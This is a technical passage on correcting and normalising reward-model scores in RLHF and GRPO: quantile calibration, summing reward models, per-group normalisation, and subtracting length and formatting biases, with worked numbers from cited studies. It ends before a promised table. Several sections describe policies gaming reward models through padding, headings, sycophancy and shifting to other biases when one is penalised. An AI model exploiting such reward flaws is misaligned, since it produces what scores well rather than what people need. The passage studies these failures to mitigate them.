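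Estimating a quantile accurately takes many samples. With K references, the standard error is up to 0.5/√K, or 0.05 for 100 references. The estimate also has a ceiling, because every response that beats all K references gets a value of 1. As the policy improves, more of its responses reach the ceiling and the reward stops distinguishing between them.

Balashankar and colleagues offer a cheaper version for scores between 0 and 1, which needs only the median m(x) of the reference scores for each prompt:

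C(x,y) = r(x,y)^(log 0.5 / log m(x)).

The formula maps the median to 0.5 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. It corrects offsets well. If the raw scores are 0, 1 and 2, applying the logistic function and then the formula gives 0.22, 0.50 and 0.76. Adding 5 to each raw score gives 0.15, 0.50 and 0.77, even though the logistic function squeezes the larger scores into the range from 0.993 to 0.999. The method works only if scores this close to 1 are stored precisely enough.

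In a test on ten prompts with 100 responses each, raw scores differed from the responses' quantiles by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.02 after each prompt's scores were corrected separately. Applying the same curve to every prompt, such as a square or square root, left an error above 0.15, which would be expected if the distortion varied by prompt. The paper calls the raw scores miscalibrated because they differ from the quantiles, whereas the calibration slope tests whether gaps between scores match annotators' choices. A reward model whose gaps matched those choices perfectly would usually still count as miscalibrated by the paper's standard, because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require scores to equal quantiles.

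Policies trained on the corrected scores had better win rates for a given KL divergence than those from several competing methods. Balashankar and colleagues then added an exponential curve to favour responses that do well under best-of-n. This raised the win rate under best-of-4 sampling by 8 to 12 per cent compared with uncorrected scores. The same curve could work for different reward models because quantiles have the same distribution whatever the original scale.

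### Adding two reward models

Developers often want a response to be good in more than one way, and add the scores of separate reward models. Suppose reward model i reports a_i·q_i + b_i(x), where q_i is the true score for its own criterion. With fixed weights w₁ and w₂, the sum is

w₁a₁q₁ + w₂a₂q₂ + (w₁b₁(x) + w₂b₂(x)).

In a weighted sum of scores, the offsets add up to a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in best-of-n and in the optimum of KL-regularised training. The scales, however, multiply the weights. If two uncorrelated scores have standard deviations of 1 and 10, their equally weighted sum correlates at 0.995 with the wider score and only 0.10 with the narrower. The narrower score then has almost no influence, although the developer believes the two criteria count equally.

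Consider three answers to a risky question. A refusal has a true helpfulness of 0 and a true safety of 2, a careful answer has 1.5 for both, and a reckless answer has a helpfulness of 2 and a safety of 0. The table compares a plain sum with a sum of log-sigmoids, using a reference value of 1 for each criterion:

| Distortion | Plain sum: refusal, careful, reckless | Sum of log-sigmoids: refusal, careful, reckless |
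|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3, 2 | −1.63, −0.95, −1.63 |
| Safety raised by 5 | 7, 8, 7 | −1.32, −0.48, −0.33 |
| Helpfulness stretched tenfold | 2, 16.5, 20 | −10.31, −0.48, −1.31 |

In the last row, the reference value for helpfulness is 10 because the stretched reward model also scores the reference. In the row above, the reference value for safety is still 1, as if the developer had not corrected the offset.

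The offset does not change which answer ranks first under the plain sum, but stretching the helpfulness scores puts the reckless answer first. Under the sum of log-sigmoids, the careful answer still ranks first after stretching, because raising a helpfulness score that is already above the reference can add almost nothing. An uncorrected offset, however, makes every answer look safe enough, so the reckless one ranks first. Even with correct offsets, stretched helpfulness scores can produce huge penalties, as the refusal's score shows.

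Choosing the weights by experiment can correct a global difference in scale, just as tuning β does for a single reward. With a tenfold difference, the wider score needs a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09, to balance the other, which is slightly below the range of a search from 0.1 to 0.9. Fixed weights also cannot correct a ratio of scales that varies by prompt, since the balance between criteria would change from one prompt to the next.

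Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested both the plain sum and the sum of log-sigmoids with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They justify the sum of log-sigmoids by arguing that it is the log probability that a response is good on both criteria, if judgements on the two are independent for that response. For example, suppose annotators would prefer response A to the reference 90 per cent of the time on each criterion, and response B 45 per cent of the time on one and 99 per cent on the other. The plain sum rates A and B equally, while the sum of log-sigmoids multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.8 at β = 1.

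A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both criteria, according to a larger reward model. The sum of log-sigmoids won more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in best-of-n with up to 191 drafts and in reinforcement learning. Some of this advantage appeared even close to the starting model, where there was little reward hacking, so that part probably came from a better balance between the criteria. The gap was much larger at high KL divergences, where the policies trained on raw scores got worse.

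The best weights for the raw scores were 0.5 in best-of-n and 0.6 in reinforcement learning, which suggests that the two reward models already had similar scales. The experiments therefore show a benefit from requiring both qualities at once, but they do not test how well the method works when the scales differ tenfold. They also measure success by the criterion the method was designed to meet. A developer who would accept a little less safety for a lot more helpfulness would do better to correct the two scales and add the scores directly, because a sum of log-sigmoids is designed to discourage that trade-off.

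## Normalising rewards during training

A correction fitted before training can go out of date as the policy changes. Many training algorithms therefore normalise the reward at every step using the mean, and often the standard deviation, of recent scores. This removes some offset and scale errors without any labels. It can also remove real differences between prompts and change the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward, even though β stays the same.

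### Five ways to normalise

Normalisation methods differ mainly in which scores they use to compute the mean m and standard deviation s: the current batch (m_B, s_B), a running average over past batches (m_t, s_t), a sample taken before training (m₀, s₀), or the group of responses to one prompt (m(x), s(x)). Whitening with batch statistics is the classic method.

| Method | Normalised reward | Global offset | Prompt-level offset | Global scale error | Prompt-level scale error |
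|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch whitening | (r − m_B)/s_B | Removed | Remains, and shrinks all gaps | Removed | Remains |
| Running statistics | (r − m_t)/s_t | Removed | Remains, and shrinks all gaps | Removed | Remains |
| Frozen statistics | (r − m₀)/s₀ | Removed | Remains, and shrinks all gaps | Removed | Remains |
| Group-mean subtraction | r − m(x) | Removed | Removed | Remains | Remains |
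| GRPO | (r − m(x))/(s(x) + ε) | Removed | Removed | Removed | Removed, with real differences in spread |

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero.

Prompt-level offsets increase the batch's standard deviation, so whitening shrinks the gaps between responses. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and D, E and F have 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The six scores have a standard deviation of 0.85, so batch whitening turns a gap of 1 into 1.17. If the reward model adds 3 to every score on the second prompt, the standard deviation rises to 1.49 and the same gap becomes 0.67, so whitening has turned a prompt-level offset into a global scale error. Whitening also leaves most of the offset in place, since A, B and C now get −1.51, −0.84 and −0.17, while D, E and F all get positive scores. Subtracting each group's mean removes the offset and gives scores of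 −1, 0 and 1 on both prompts. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

Running statistics are less noisy than those of a single batch, but they lag. If each new batch has a weight of 1 per cent in the average, the running mean takes about 69 batches to cover half of a sudden change in the scores. Until the mean catches up, all outputs from a policy that has just improved have a positive offset in their rewards.

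Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, freeze the statistics instead. Before training a model to answer medical questions, they sample responses from the starting policy and compute each reward's mean and standard deviation once. They normalise every later score with these values and clip it to a range such as −5 to 5. They argue that statistics computed during training fluctuate most at the beginning, when the policy changes fastest, and so destabilise the objective. Their experiments compare ways of weighting several rewards and do not test this argument. A drawback of freezing is that, with a range of −5 to 5, scores that rise more than five standard deviations above the starting mean are all clipped to the same value.

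### Why the order of normalisation and KL penalty matters

Suppose the algorithm normalises the reward first and then subtracts the KL penalty. Leaving out the mean, which cancels, the quantity it maximises is the average of

r/s − β · log(π/π_ref) = (1/s) · ( r − βs · log(π/π_ref) ).

The effective KL coefficient is therefore βs, where s is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores. If a scale error multiplies every score by a, it also multiplies s by a, so dividing by s removes the error. But s also depends on the policy. As the policy concentrates on good responses, their scores become more alike, s falls, and the effective KL penalty weakens.

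The running example shows how far this can go. Start with A, B and C equally likely and β = 1, train to the optimum, measure s again on the new policy's responses, and repeat:

| Round | Standard deviation = effective KL coefficient | Optimal probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.06, 0.21, 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.03, 0.15, 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.01, 0.10, 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.00, 0.06, 0.93 |

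The process ends only when the policy always answers C. With β = 2, it instead settles at an effective coefficient of about 1.46, but for any β below about 1.25 there is no such stable point. The collapse looks harmless here because the reward model is accurate. If B had a bonus that ranked it first, the policy would collapse onto B in the same way.

In a batch with many prompts, differences between the prompts' mean scores keep s above zero. If the policy always gives the best response to each of the two prompts above, and the second prompt has its offset of 3, the scores are 2 and 4.5 and their standard deviation is 1.25. The penalty then still has an effect, but its strength depends on an offset that is unrelated to the quality of the responses.

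The other order is to subtract the penalty first and normalise the sum:

( r − β · log(π/π_ref) − m ) / s,

where m and s now describe the sum. Dividing by s shrinks the reward and the penalty equally, so their ratio stays as it was, and so does the scale error. With doubled scores and β = 1, training still heads for a policy that gives C 87 per cent of the time instead of 67. This is easy to miss, because at the first step the penalty is zero and the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 with or without the doubling. PPO implementations usually work in this order, since they subtract the penalty from the reward at each token and whiten the resulting advantages.

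Normalising the sum r − β · log(π/π_ref) mostly changes the step size. Near the optimum, the sum is almost the same for every response, so its spread s becomes tiny and dividing by s magnifies any remaining noise.

The original GRPO normalises the reward and adds the penalty to the loss separately, so the penalty's effective coefficient is β · s(x), which varies by prompt. With right-or-wrong rewards and β = 0.04, the coefficient is 0.02 on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 0.004 on one that it solves 1 or 99 per cent of the time. Applying frozen statistics before adding the penalty avoids both problems. It removes a global scale error and keeps the effective coefficient at β · s₀ throughout training.

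### The weight GRPO puts on each prompt

Suppose an automatic checker gives each response a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the policy solves a prompt with probability p. The average reward is p, so without the division the average update points along ∇p, the gradient of the success rate. The reward's variance is

p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p(1 − p),

so in a large group, dividing by the standard deviation turns the update into

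∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The prompt's weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is its success rate. This weight is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows towards both extremes. As Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, GRPO then maximises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the average success rate. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 increases this objective as much as raising it from 0.50 to about 0.54.

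Real groups are small, which limits the effect. The last two columns below are for groups of eight:

| Success rate p | Weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) | Relative to p = 0.5, large groups | Relative to p = 0.5, groups of 8 | Groups of 8 with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 92% |

If all eight responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, their rewards have no spread and the group produces no update. In any other group the standard deviation is at least 0.33, so dividing by it multiplies the update by at most 3.02, compared with 2 for an even split. At p = 0.01, most groups produce no update, and the rest are multiplied by about one and a half times the factor for an even split, instead of five times.

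Hard prompts still move the policy less than medium ones. If a single adjustable logit controls the success rate p, then ∇p = p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. In large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards reduces this difference to a factor of about 5.

Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with solve rates measured for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With large groups, problems solved less than 10 or more than 90 per cent of the time would supply 24.7 per cent of the total gradient with the division and 13.9 per cent without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, these problems supplied 17.0 per cent with the division and 14.3 per cent without it.

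For right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes only the scale of each prompt's reward. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for this, which is that the normalised reward, averaged over groups, must equal αR + c for every response, where R is the original reward. Rewards with only two possible values always satisfy this condition, but a reward model's scores may not. With groups of two, the higher score becomes 1 and the lower −1, whatever the gap. If responses A, B and C are equally likely, their average normalised rewards are −0.67, 0 and 0.67, whether their scores are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 100. The division then discards the sizes of the gaps, as the quantile correction does, though larger groups preserve more of this information.

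### Whether to drop the division

Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also drops GRPO's normalisation by response length. The argument for not dividing by the standard deviation is that if the goal is a high average success rate, a one-point improvement should count the same on every prompt. If the reward is accurate, a small spread means that the responses really are similar, and dividing by it introduces a prompt-level scale error, whereas if the reward model has compressed the gaps between responses, dividing corrects such an error. It is impossible to tell which case applies from the group's scores alone.

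Forecasting provides a clear example of harm. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, train a language model to state probabilities for future events. The reward is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the model earns the highest average score by reporting the true probability. All the forecasts in a group face the same outcome, but the spread of their rewards depends on what that outcome is. They prove that subtracting the mean preserves the correct target, whereas dividing by the standard deviation shifts it. In the limit of large groups, an outcome with true probability q(k) gets a target proportional to

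q(k) / (σ_k + ε),

where σ_k is the spread of the rewards when outcome k occurs.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 and the model's forecasts cluster around that value. With the Brier score, which penalises squared error, small differences between forecasts change the reward four times as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens. The division therefore cuts the weight of failures to a quarter, and the target becomes 0.94. Once forecasts reach 0.94, the target moves to 0.98, and so on towards certainty. With more than two outcomes, the shift can also flatten the forecast. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division worsened probability scores but barely changed the accuracy of the top prediction, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the damage.

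The argument for keeping the division by the standard deviation is that it can speed up training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a simple class of policies, the curvature of a prompt's success rate is at most proportional to its reward variance. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes, so longer steps are safe where it is low. Dividing by the standard deviation lengthens the steps on prompts with low reward variance, where curvature is also low. The paper's guarantee for GRPO is stronger than its guarantee for undivided updates if the average standard deviation within prompts stays below 0.4 during training. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per prompt and no interference between prompts.

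In experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with division by each group's standard deviation was about 3 percentage points more accurate on easy problems after 300 steps than one trained without it, and about 7 points more accurate on hard ones. The lead narrowed later. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also did worse than dividing by each group's. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, all three methods ended with about the same accuracy.

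Other results are less decisive. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the solve rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, against 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. But a right-or-wrong reward never has a standard deviation above 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update, and some of the lead may come from larger steps. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, and standard GRPO reached 0.526. The difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

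Ge and colleagues also propose a variant that combines some of both benefits. It samples each prompt with probability proportional to the prompt's standard deviation, then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so the overall direction matches that of the undivided objective, while each step is still sized to suit its prompt. At 7 billion parameters, this variant performed slightly better than the other methods.

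Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that training gives too little credit to right answers on hard prompts, a problem that neither choice solves. When p = 0.01, a group of eight produces an update only if it contains at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 0.125. A right answer then gets a centred reward of at most 0.875 instead of 0.99. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives at most 2.65, whereas the true mean and standard deviation would give 9.95. This bias exists only within groups that produce an update. The centred reward is unbiased when averaged over all groups, including those with no signal.

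Most of this evidence comes from right-or-wrong rewards. A learned reward model adds another consideration, because its scores are almost never exactly equal.

### Noise in near-tied groups

Suppose three responses are equally good, but small errors in the reward model give them scores of 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02. GRPO turns these into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same values it gives to true scores of 0, 1 and 2, so a difference of 0.01 moves the policy as strongly as a difference of 1. The constant ε helps only if it is about as large as the spread of the scores, but it is typically 0.0001.

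Batch-level scaling subtracts each group's mean but divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch. If the batch contains this near-tied group and the informative group with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the centred scores have a standard deviation of 0.58. The informative group gets −1.73, 0 and 1.73, and the near-tied group gets −0.017, 0 and 0.017, so the noise stays a hundred times smaller than the informative differences. Batch-level scaling also preserves any real prompt-level scale error, so a prompt whose score gaps the reward model has compressed still has little effect on the policy.

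*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a model of how often such noise reverses the direction of an update. If each score has independent noise with standard deviation σ, subtracting the mean of G responses leaves noise of

σ · √(1 − 1/G).

In a group of eight, suppose one response has a true score one standard deviation above the group's average. If the reward noise has σ = 0.5 and the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the response is scored on the wrong side of the average 42 per cent of the time. If the true standard deviation is 1, this falls to under 2 per cent. Most responses lie closer to the average and change sign more often. Dropping the division by the group's standard deviation does not correct any signs, but it keeps the updates small for the group whose true scores vary less.

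Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within a group can reverse which behaviour training favours. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines a choice between an attempt that sometimes fails and an option with a reliable reward. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1.02, a failed one earns 0, and the reliable option always earns 1. If 95 per cent of attempts succeed, they earn 0.97 on average, so the policy should choose the reliable option. Suppose also that each group has eight responses, four of each kind. In 81 per cent of groups, every attempt succeeds and the rewards differ by only 0.02, but the division turns this small difference into a strong push towards attempting. When an attempt fails, the standard deviation is much larger, so the push towards the reliable option is weaker. On average, attempts get a normalised reward of about 0.75 and the reliable option gets −0.75. Subtracting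 the mean without dividing would give −0.016 and 0.016, which correctly favours the reliable option.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found the problem in a system that recommends films. Several people had answered each request, and one version of the reward was the share of them who named the recommended title. If only one list in a group contains a title that anyone named, that list gets the same normalised reward whether 1 person in 40 named the title or all 40 did. In one run with this reward, the policy's KL divergence jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. If the reward is instead 1 for any title that someone named, the divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51 in groups of eight.

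The failure seems to have been a worst case. With an added control on the length of the lists, a 2-billion-parameter model trained normally on the fractional reward, recovering 22.5 per cent of the named titles with division by group and 22.0 per cent with division by batch. With the 1-or-0 reward, it recovered 22.5 and 21.8 per cent. At larger model sizes, the choice between group and batch division made little difference for the 1-or-0 reward. Group-level division can therefore be worth using despite its noise, but a developer who uses it with a reward model should check how many groups have a reward spread no larger than the reward model's scoring error.

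### Several rewards in one run

Training that combines several rewards can normalise their sum, or normalise each reward before adding them. Normalising the sum rescales every reward by the same factor, so the reward with the widest spread of scores still dominates.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward within its group before adding:

A = Σ_k w_k · (r_k − m_k(x)) / s_k(x),

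where w_k is the weight of reward k. They then whiten A over the batch, so that adding more rewards does not enlarge the updates. Their argument is that GRPO loses information. If one of two responses satisfies neither of two requirements, GRPO gives the same normalised rewards whether the other response satisfies one of them or both. Normalising separately makes the difference twice as large when it satisfies both.

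They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for correct format. These are averages over five runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO on the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Sum with no division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Each reward normalised first | 32.8% | 80.7% |

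Without the division, the model failed completely on format, which Liu and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Another possible explanation is the difference in scale between the two rewards. When all the responses in a group make equally good calls, only the format reward separates them, and GRPO's division scales that difference up to match those in other groups. Without the division, it stays small compared with differences in the correctness reward, which has a much wider range.

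The gains were uneven in mathematics, where the rewards were for a correct answer and for staying under 4,000 tokens. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, normalising the rewards separately improved accuracy on all five benchmarks, including from 23.1 to 29.4 per cent on AIME, a set of competition problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised AIME accuracy from 50.2 to 53.1 per cent but slightly lowered accuracy on two other benchmarks. Separate normalisation reduced the share of overlong answers in every case. Verma (2026) describes a worse experience with GDPO in "The Per-Channel Idea That Failed", a chapter of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*.

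Equal spreads do not guarantee that the weights work as intended. Both rewards in the mathematics runs had the same range, but the length limit was much easier to satisfy. Halving the length reward's weight barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model broke the limit. Liu and colleagues got better control by granting the length reward only to correct answers. This change, combined with separate normalisation, raised AIME accuracy to 57.7 per cent.

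Separate normalisation can also amplify noise in each reward. Suppose three responses score 0, 1 and 2 for correctness, and 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00 for style, where the style differences are only noise. Normalised separately, the rewards are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for correctness and 1.22, 0 and −1.22 for style. They cancel exactly, so the policy learns nothing from the group despite its clear differences in correctness. Normalising the sum would have given −1.22, 0 and 1.22, because the style noise barely changes the differences between the summed rewards.

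Frozen statistics avoid this cancellation. If style scores had a standard deviation of 1 across the reference sample, the differences of 0.01 stay at 0.01, while a reward that ranges over ten points is still scaled down to match the others. Xu and colleagues use frozen statistics to combine yes-or-no checks with unbounded reward-model scores before GRPO normalises the total.

Their first way of weighting the normalised rewards shows how an offset can return at this stage. It adjusted each weight λ_k to equalise the shares

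λ_k · r̄_k / Σ_j λ_j · r̄_j,

where r̄_k is the mean of reward k over the batch. The weights oscillated, and the model stopped using some of its skills. Xu and colleagues blame differences in how quickly the model learns each skill. The formula has a problem of its own, though. Normalisation puts every mean close to zero at the start, so the shares are ratios of very small numbers. With equal weights, means of 0.02 and 0.01 give shares of 67 and 33 per cent, while means of 0.02 and −0.01 give 200 and −100 per cent. They replaced this rule with weights that depend mainly on how far each reward is from a target, how often its scores are low and how strongly it correlates with the others. On 100 difficult medical questions, physicians then found 9 severe errors instead of 21.

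## Offsets tied to features of the response

In the running example, suppose B is 150 tokens longer than A and C, and the reward model adds a point for every hundred tokens. Leaving out the part of the bonus that all three responses share, A, B and C score 0, 2.5 and 2 instead of 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the prompt's mean gives −1.5, 1 and 0.5, and then dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.39, 0.93 and 0.46. Centring and whitening apply the same shift and scale to every response to a prompt, so they keep B first. Best-of-n still returns B, and the optimal policy in KL-regularised training still favours it.

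Removing the bonus requires subtracting a different amount from each response. Here, subtracting one point per hundred tokens restores the gaps of 1 between A, B and C. The same applies to a bonus for headings, bullet points or a confident tone.

### Estimating the bonus and subtracting it

The simplest repair is to subtract a fixed length penalty from the reward, giving r(x,y) − α·L(y), where L(y) is the response's length and the developer chooses α. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried α = 0.001 per character on many public reward models in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. No single α can suit all of them, because a reward model whose scores spread ten times as widely needs a penalty ten times as large.

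Their own method estimates the bonus from the scores. It assumes that each score is the true score plus a bonus b(L) that depends only on length. To estimate b at a given length, one can average the scores of all responses of about that length. The corrected gap between two responses is then

(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) − (average score near L(y₁) − average score near L(y₂)).

The main version replaces the plain average with a locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight and outliers little. The method needs no labels or training, and it corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. It needs many responses at each length and a bonus that changes gradually with length. It also relies on the much stronger assumption that long and short responses are equally good on average.

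Across 33 reward models, the calibration cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. The fixed penalty cut it only to 0.21 and left some models preferring short responses. Applying the penalty and then the calibration raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by 3.11 percentage points on average. Calibrating for headings, lists and bold text instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

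Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to pick training pairs for DPO. With one Llama-3-8B policy, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 41.0 per cent with the original scores, 48.4 per cent with the fixed length penalty and 50.5 per cent with the calibration. Most of the gain therefore came from penalising length at all, and the rest from estimating the length bonus more carefully.

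### Bonuses that do not follow a straight line

A linear length penalty corrects a length bonus poorly if the bonus levels off. If a reward model adds one point evenly over the first hundred tokens and nothing after that, a penalty of one point per hundred tokens cancels the bonus for responses of 50 and 100 tokens, but it scores a 400-token response three points too low.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found roughly this shape. Scores rose steeply with length among short responses, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly for very long ones. Their method first trains an ordinary reward model. A small second network then sees only a response's length and learns to produce outputs that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward. Finally, the reward model trains further on

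pairwise loss + |correlation between its scores and the small network's outputs|.

The two networks alternate every eight steps so that the fitted curve keeps up with the changing scores. This method changes the reward model itself, so a developer cannot apply it to stored scores.

The retrained reward model was less accurate on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer response, more accurate on the others, and slightly less accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the model no longer using length as a shortcut, since always picking the longer response would give 100 per cent accuracy on the first group, which makes up 58 per cent of the test set. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the model had stopped recognising good long answers. The policy results are more reassuring because, according to Lamparth and colleagues, who reviewed the work, length-adjusted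 win rates rose and responses got shorter in all seven settings tested.

Other methods act on the reward model's hidden states. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that a correlation coefficient captures only linear relations, so they penalise an estimate of the mutual information between the hidden states and a feature such as length. Mutual information is zero only if the hidden states contain no information about the feature. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a network could represent length without using it in the score.

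Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only the weight vector w that turns a hidden state into a score. For each feature they find the direction C in which hidden states move as the feature increases, and replace w with

w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

λ is set to the value that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than a fixed amount. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, 18.0 on a set of style conflicts from Chatbot Arena and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench.

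In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse response has the more attractive style, so a reward model that had learned to penalize long, formatted answers would also improve on these pairs. The better evidence comes from best-of-n and GRPO, where Liu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge the results and found less padding and sycophancy at about the same quality.

### When the fit mixes prompts

When a curve is fitted to responses from many prompts, a prompt-level offset can look like an effect of length. For example, a reward model might have no length bonus but score every response to some prompts too low, by a point for each hundred tokens in the prompt's typical answer. If length varies mostly between prompts, the fitted curve falls by nearly a point per hundred tokens. Subtracting the curve turns a harmless offset into a harmful one that depends on the response, because the longer of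 two responses to the same prompt now gets a bonus that it did not have before.

Lamparth and colleagues found signs of this when they tested Huang and colleagues' calibration method in best-of-64. The absolute correlation between score and length, averaged over five reward models, fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval responses. But it rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-n selects from. The table gives the within-prompt correlations before and after calibration for AlpacaEval and for GSM8K mathematics problems. The last column gives the length-adjusted win rate of responses chosen with calibrated scores against those chosen with the original scores.

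| Reward model | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama-3.1-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2% |

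Quality rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the accuracy of the answers chosen by the Allen Institute model fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. The test used the same correction strength for every reward model, and tuning it might have helped. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both the scores and the lengths before fitting would address the cause directly.

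Even a correction that works within prompts can lower quality. Lamparth and colleagues also tested a method that compares long and short responses to the same prompt to find a length direction in the hidden state, and removes it. This brought the AlpacaEval correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models. Win rates were between 51.5 and 54.4 per cent for four of them, but only 46.2 per cent for the Allen Institute model, which had slightly favoured short responses before the correction.

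### How subtraction changes the scale

Subtracting a bonus also changes how widely the scores spread, which matters in KL-regularised training. Let φ₁, …, φ_K be features measured on a fixed set of test responses (the audit set), and let g₁, …, g_K be the coefficients from regressing the scores on them. Write ‖r‖² for the average of r² over the audit set and G_ij for the average of φ_i·φ_j. If r′ = r − g_i·φ_i is the corrected score, expanding the square gives

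‖r′‖² = ‖r‖² − 2g_i · (average of φ_i·r) + g_i² · G_ii.

What the regression leaves unexplained has no correlation with any feature, so the average of φ_i·r is Σ_j G_ij·g_j. Substituting this gives the identity of Lamparth and colleagues:

‖r′‖² = ‖r‖² − g_i · ( g_i·G_ii + 2 Σ_{j≠i} G_ij·g_j ).

Removing one feature's term always lowers the mean square if the features are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, removing the term can lower the mean square further or raise it. In one of the paper's examples, length has a coefficient of 0.5, two other features have coefficients of 1, and length's correlations with them are −0.6 and −0.4. Removing the length term raises the mean square from 1.25 to 2.

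The paper's rescaled correction restores the original spread:

α · (r − g_i·φ_i), with α = ‖r‖ / ‖r′‖.

Training on the plain corrected score with a KL coefficient of β has the same optimum as training on the rescaled score with a coefficient of αβ. If the subtraction shrinks the scores, α is above 1, and training on the plain corrected score keeps the policy closer to the reference policy for reasons unrelated to length. The scores should be centred on each prompt's mean before α is calculated, because a large offset would dominate both averages and push α towards 1.

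A small case shows how this can mislead. Let the learned score be quality + length + headings. Under the reference policy, each of the three is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Length has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others, which are uncorrelated with each other. With β = 1, and the reference policy's own responses as the audit set, training raises the averages by these amounts:

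| Score used in training | Mean square | KL divergence | Length | Headings | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 5 | 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Length subtracted | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Length subtracted, then rescaled | 5 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The coefficient on headings is still 1 after the length correction, and at equal KL divergence the policy uses slightly more headings than before. The apparent one-third drop in the bias towards headings between the top two rows comes entirely from the smaller scale. Length still rises in the bottom row, although it is no longer rewarded, because responses with better content and more headings tend to be longer.

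### An experiment with a length penalty

Removing one bonus can lead a policy to exploit another, an effect that Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds, with β = 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per response.

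They then asked each policy 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. These are the averages over seeds:

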